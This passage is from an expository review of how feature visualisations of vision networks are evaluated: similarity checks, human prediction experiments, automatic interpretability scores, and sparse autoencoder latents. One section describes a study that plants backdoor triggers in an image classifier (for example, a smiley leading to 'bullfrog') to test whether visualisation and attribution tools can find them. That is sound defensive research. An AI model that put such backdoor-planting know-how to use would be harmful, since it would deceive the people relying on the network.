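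A good score is partly a result of the method itself, because the penalty favours images whose activations stay close to those of a photograph. With a very large λ, the image remains the photograph. Comparing each image with its own starting photograph would have inflated the result, but Hamblin and colleagues left that comparison out.

It is more interesting that the images score higher than real photographs, but this may only mean that they are more stereotyped. Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern shared by the whole class and variation specific to that photograph, and the two parts have equal variance. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. If accentuation halves the variance of the specific part in one image, its correlation with the other photographs rises to 0.58. That image would represent the class well but might poorly explain the unusual photograph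 it came from.

The method can also add features that the original image lacked. When Hamblin and colleagues accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the image changed a great deal, even though the original photograph inhibited that logit. A photograph that already shows a feature perfectly would barely change. The amount of change therefore doesn't indicate how strongly the feature was present.

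One fix is to cover the picture with an attribution map, so that only regions that contributed to the unit's response remain visible. The map uses one scale for many images, so a photograph without the feature can be entirely hidden. This is sensible, but the picture then also depends on the attribution method and any faults it has.

Accentuation used this way can help explain mistakes. A network had classified a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, and accentuating "truck" turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. But the first term still rewards ever higher activation, so an accentuated image may activate the unit more strongly than any photograph does.

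### Scores for newer methods

No feature visualisation method from 2025 or 2026 appears to have a published score on the similarity check. Researchers have instead used related measures, such as the "plausibility score" in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which measures how far a visualisation's activations in the intermediate layers are from those of real images of the class. MACO did better on this score than the method from *Feature Visualization* in three networks. *Sparks of Explainability* also warns that any method with a learned prior will score well, because the prior forces its images to look natural. The similarity check probably has the same weakness.

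*VITAL* would also have an advantage, because it matches the activations of real photographs. The paper compares images of five dog breeds by their activations just before the network's last layer, plotted so that images with similar activations lie close together. The photographs formed five separate clusters, and *VITAL*'s images fell in the middle of the right ones. Images made with the 2017 Fourier method all fell in one spot, away from every photograph. DeepInversion, another method that uses statistics of real images' activations, also put its images in the right clusters, but the dogs in them were hard to recognise, so natural activations near the end of the network evidently don't guarantee a readable picture.

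*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) makes a similar comparison to test attribution methods. It measures how much an altered image's activations differ from the original's in each layer, using cosine similarity and mean squared difference. The squared difference grows when activations become stronger, even if their proportions stay the same. It could easily be added to the check on feature visualisations, and would show the gap in activation strength that rank correlation doesn't measure.

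## Measuring whether the pictures help people

To test whether a feature visualisation helps people understand a unit, researchers show people the visualisation and ask them to predict how the unit will respond to new images. Someone who has learned what the unit responds to should predict better than someone who hasn't. This needs its own test because a visualisation could help people even if it fails the similarity check, or pass the check without helping anyone.

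### Chance and fair comparisons

In most of these tests, people see two new images and choose the one that activates the unit more. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% on average. If we assume that people either know the answer or guess, an accuracy of p means they knew it in a fraction 2p − 1 of the trials. An accuracy of 80% then means they knew the answer in 60% of trials, and an accuracy of 60% means they knew it in 20%.

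People may score above 50% without seeing any pictures of the unit. Many units respond more to objects than to empty sky, for instance, so people may guess correctly from the new images alone. A fair test therefore includes people who see no pictures of the unit. It should also include people who see the unit's dataset examples. One pass over a dataset yields these examples for every unit in the network, so synthetic pictures are worth the extra computation only if they add something the photographs lack.

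### Synthetic pictures against photographs

Borowski and colleagues, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran this test on hidden channels of InceptionV1. Each trial went as follows:

1. The participant saw nine reference images that strongly activate the channel and nine that give it very low values. These were either photographs or feature visualisations.
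2. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range on 50,000 ImageNet images.
3. The participant chose the photograph that activates the channel more strongly and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen showed the correct answer.

In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as references, 82% with feature visualisations, and close to 50% with no references. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with feature visualisations.

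The second experiment tested 23 people on 80 channels. Ten were specialists, and they did no better than the other 13. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for feature visualisations. With a single strongly activating reference, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 64% for feature visualisations. Many papers print just one feature visualisation per unit, so their readers probably learn less than these participants did with the full set.

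Photographs have an advantage in this task because they resemble the new images. If a unit responds to feathers, and both its reference photographs and the correct new photograph show birds on branches, a participant can match the branches and get the right answer without noticing the feathers. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to understand how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to test on photographs, but a high score doesn't show that participants knew which part of the image the unit responded to.

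The averages also hide large differences between channels. For one channel, only four of the ten people were right with feature visualisations, while nine were right with photographs. For another, the result was reversed. Ten answers per channel is a small sample, but these results suggest that looking at both kinds of picture is safer than relying on either alone.

### Predicting what happens when part of an image is covered

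Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which matching whole scenes is little help. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

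The experiment covered 18 channels of InceptionV1. Of the 323 crowd workers who took part, the analysis includes 50 for each kind of reference, all of whom passed the quality checks.

| Pictures of the unit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 68% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

The 68% comes from the paper's abstract, but its results section gives 67%. Either way, the differences between the kinds of picture were not statistically significant.

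Supporters of feature visualisation argue that it isolates what causes a unit to fire. If so, people should have done better with it than with photographs on this kind of task. They did about equally well with both, whereas photographs had led by ten points in the earlier task. Some of that lead may have come from people matching whole scenes, though the two tasks differ in other ways too.

Knowing about the particular unit added little to common sense. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that two rules that use no information about the unit would each score 63%. One is to always choose the copy that leaves the main object more visible, and the other is to always choose the copy in which the covered patch has less contrast.

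The low scores may partly reflect a hard task. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers. In some trials the two copies had similar activations, and accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation. The square also covers 16% of the image, so it may hide several features or only part of the relevant one.

### Newer networks and less extreme images

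InceptionV1 may be unusually easy to interpret, so results for it might not hold for other networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first task on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, with 84 randomly chosen units from each network and 30 people per unit. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and two had learned from 400 million captioned images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

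With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every network. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs in all seven networks where the researchers tried them. The researchers didn't try them on the two vision transformers because they knew of no method they considered sound. Feature visualisations worked considerably better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but photographs still worked better for both.

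All these results come from new images at the extremes of a unit's range. For two networks, a ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of it, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same reference images but also tested people on less extreme new images, at about the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations and the matching percentiles at the low end. Accuracy with photographs as references dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and fell further at the other two. When the references were feature visualisations, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th. How well people predicted a unit at the extremes was not a reliable guide to how well they predicted it on the harder images.

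An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 photographs do, yet the feature visualisations barely helped people recognise it as strongly activating.

Some of the drop was bound to happen, because the two images in a pair come to activate the unit by more similar amounts. If a unit's activations followed a bell curve, the original pairs would be about 7 standard deviations apart, and the pairs at the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles would be 4.7, 3.3 and 2.1 apart. As the gap shrinks, incidental details of the two photographs are more likely to determine which one activates the unit more.

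Alternatively, the units may respond to something different at the 95th percentile, which would make the references irrelevant. Zimmermann and colleagues think this unlikely because the activations of 15 units they plotted had a single smooth peak, with no separate bump for strong responses. That argument seems weak because a histogram shows how often each activation occurs, not what is in the images. A unit that shifts gradually from faces to flags could have the same smooth curve.

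Even the hardest version paired a fairly high activation with a fairly low one. People in the three studies never compared two images from the middle of the range or saw reference images from there. Researchers could test the middle by showing people photographs from each tenth of a unit's activation range and asking them to place a new photograph on that scale.

### Replacing the people with a program

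Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing every unit of InceptionV1 would cost about 25,000 dollars. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed simulating such experiments on a computer. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel turned the two-image task into an automatic score.

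Their program uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For each new image q, it computes the average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call the result Δ(q). If q⁺ is the correct answer and q⁻ the wrong one, the estimated probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

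where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

Suppose the correct image has similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 to the two sets of references, and the wrong one has 0.35 and 0.4. The values of Δ are 0.2 and −0.05, a difference of 0.25. The paper gives α as 0.16. Since similarities lie between −1 and 1, multiplying the difference by 0.16 would keep p below 0.66, but many units score far higher. Presumably the program divides by 0.16 instead, which gives p = 0.83 here.

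The score agrees well with human accuracy across units, with a correlation of 0.80. The researchers estimate that the highest correlation possible, given the noise in the human data, is about 0.82. They then used the score to pick units that nobody had tested, taking the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest from each of two networks. In a new experiment with 236 people, accuracy was highest for the high-scoring units and lowest for the low-scoring ones, as predicted.

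Zimmermann and colleagues later scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 had the highest score, which supports the suspicion that it is an easy test for interpretability methods. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower (correlation −0.54).

A high score means that a unit's strongly activating images look alike and differ from its weakly activating ones, but the unit may not be useful to the network. A ResNet-50 scored above chance before any training, when its units seemed to respond largely to colour. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with ones that are harder for people to recognise.

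Like the human task, the score focuses on extremes, since its main version uses the same kind of image pairs. The researchers also compared the networks using images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles. The program makes such tests easy to run, so it could also compute a separate score for each part of a unit's range. Researchers would first need to check these scores against people's answers, because the resemblance that predicts those answers at the extremes may not predict them in the middle.

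### Finding a planted fault

People often want these pictures for a more practical purpose, such as finding out why a network makes mistakes. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted faults in a network to test whether the pictures help with this. They briefly retrained a ResNet50 on ImageNet with a few altered images or labels, so that it learned to give a wrong answer whenever one of twelve features, called triggers, was present. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

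| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted into the image | a smiley emoji leads to "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style of the whole image | the look of elephant skin leads to "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Object already in the photograph | a fork leads to "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

In the first half of the study, Casper and colleagues pasted the small pictures into 100 photographs and made attribution maps with 16 methods, both for the ResNet50 and for a VGG19 with the same triggers. They then measured how closely each map correlated with a mask that is 1 on the pasted picture and 0 elsewhere. They also scored an edge detector for comparison.

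Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient and four methods that alter parts of the input did slightly better than the edge detector on average. The paper reports no such advantage for the other ten, which include integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. Occlusion is well suited to a compact pasted picture, but the researchers warn that it can work poorly for very small features, large features and combinations of features.

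A blank map would be another natural baseline, but its correlation is undefined because it has the same value everywhere. The measure also assumes that the network uses the whole pasted picture. If the network used only a quarter of it and a map marked exactly that quarter, the map would be correct but its correlation would be 0.48. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that the method is wrong, though scoring no higher than an edge detector is still a bad sign.

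In the second half, the researchers assumed that nobody had any images containing the trigger. They tried seven existing methods for synthesising images and two new ones. For each method and trigger, they made 100 pictures and kept the ten that scored best in the optimisation. They asked 1,000 people to identify the triggers, with 100 people for each method and another 100 who saw the pictures from all nine. Each question had eight options, so a guess had a 12.5% chance of being right. If 100 people all guessed, usually between 6% and 19% of them would be right.

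No method helped people find the right trigger more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers. Feature visualisations built from wave coefficients, as in the 2017 recipe, showed no convincing success. But visualising the logit of the wrong class was among the best approaches when a small network generated the image by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Both versions maximised the same logit, so the difference must come from how they constrained the image. Visualising hidden units that strongly affected the logit helped less than visualising the logit itself, perhaps because detecting a trigger depends on many units, each of which also responds to other things.

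The other successful methods searched for a small image that makes the network give the wrong answer when pasted into photographs. One of the new methods then searched for real image patches that activate the network similarly. People who saw the pictures from all nine methods did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods achieve more than attribution maps with less information. The two halves of their study use different measures, so this comparison is loose. Someone who already has photographs containing the trigger may not need a map, because a smiley in every misclassified photograph is easy to notice. The second half probably also makes the task too easy, because choosing from eight options is easier than naming a trigger unprompted and, as the researchers point out, planted triggers tend to be learned more strongly than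 accidental faults.

### Sparse autoencoder latents and written descriptions

Evidence is mixed on whether sparse autoencoder latents in vision networks are easier to understand than neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues applied their automatic score to a layer's own units and to the latents of two kinds of sparse autoencoder, and found no systematic difference.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that latents were clearly easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers sampled 640 displays per layer, some for neurons and some for latents. They and 16 people from outside the field rated each display as interpretable (1), possibly interpretable (0.5) or not (0), without knowing which kind of unit it showed. Both groups gave latents higher ratings at every layer. Both kinds of unit were generally easier to interpret in the early and late layers than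 in the middle ones, where latents responded to things like vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects.

The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. The raters judged whether they could see a common theme in the images, while the automatic score estimates whether someone could use the images to recognise a new one. A latent can have a clear theme that doesn't predict its other responses. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) looked for a latent in DINOv2 that responds to Brazil and found one that fired on Brazilian imagery. But the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. A rater who had seen only the Brazilian pictures would probably have called the latent interpretable and not expected it to respond to lamps. A prediction test would reveal this only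 if its new images came from a different collection than the reference images.

Researchers are also automating these ratings. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures how clear a unit's examples are and whether they contain several distinct themes, and compares the results with people's judgements.

Language models can now also write a description of each unit. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) outlines the usual procedure, which comes from work on text. A model reads examples that activate a unit and writes a description, and a second step tests whether the description predicts the unit's activations on other examples. Of the two main systems, OpenAI's has a model estimate the activations from the description, while EleutherAI's Delphi has it judge only whether each example activates the unit, which makes Delphi about 150 times cheaper.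 Because a yes-or-no test ignores activation magnitude, a description that fits the unit's weak responses but misses what makes it fire strongly could still score well.

Casper and colleagues tried something similar for images in 2023, using one model to caption ten image patches and ChatGPT to summarise what the captions had in common. This worked when the patches all showed cats or children but mostly failed for black and white objects and red cars. Current models would probably do better.

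Tests that score written descriptions also need a control. For tests on text, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that the data contained structural shortcuts that could inflate the scores. For instance, if the examples that activate a unit were usually longer than the others, a model could tell them apart without using the description. One control is to repeat the test with a description of a different unit and see how far the score falls. This serves the same purpose as the group in the occlusion experiment who saw no pictures of the unit and still got 60% right.
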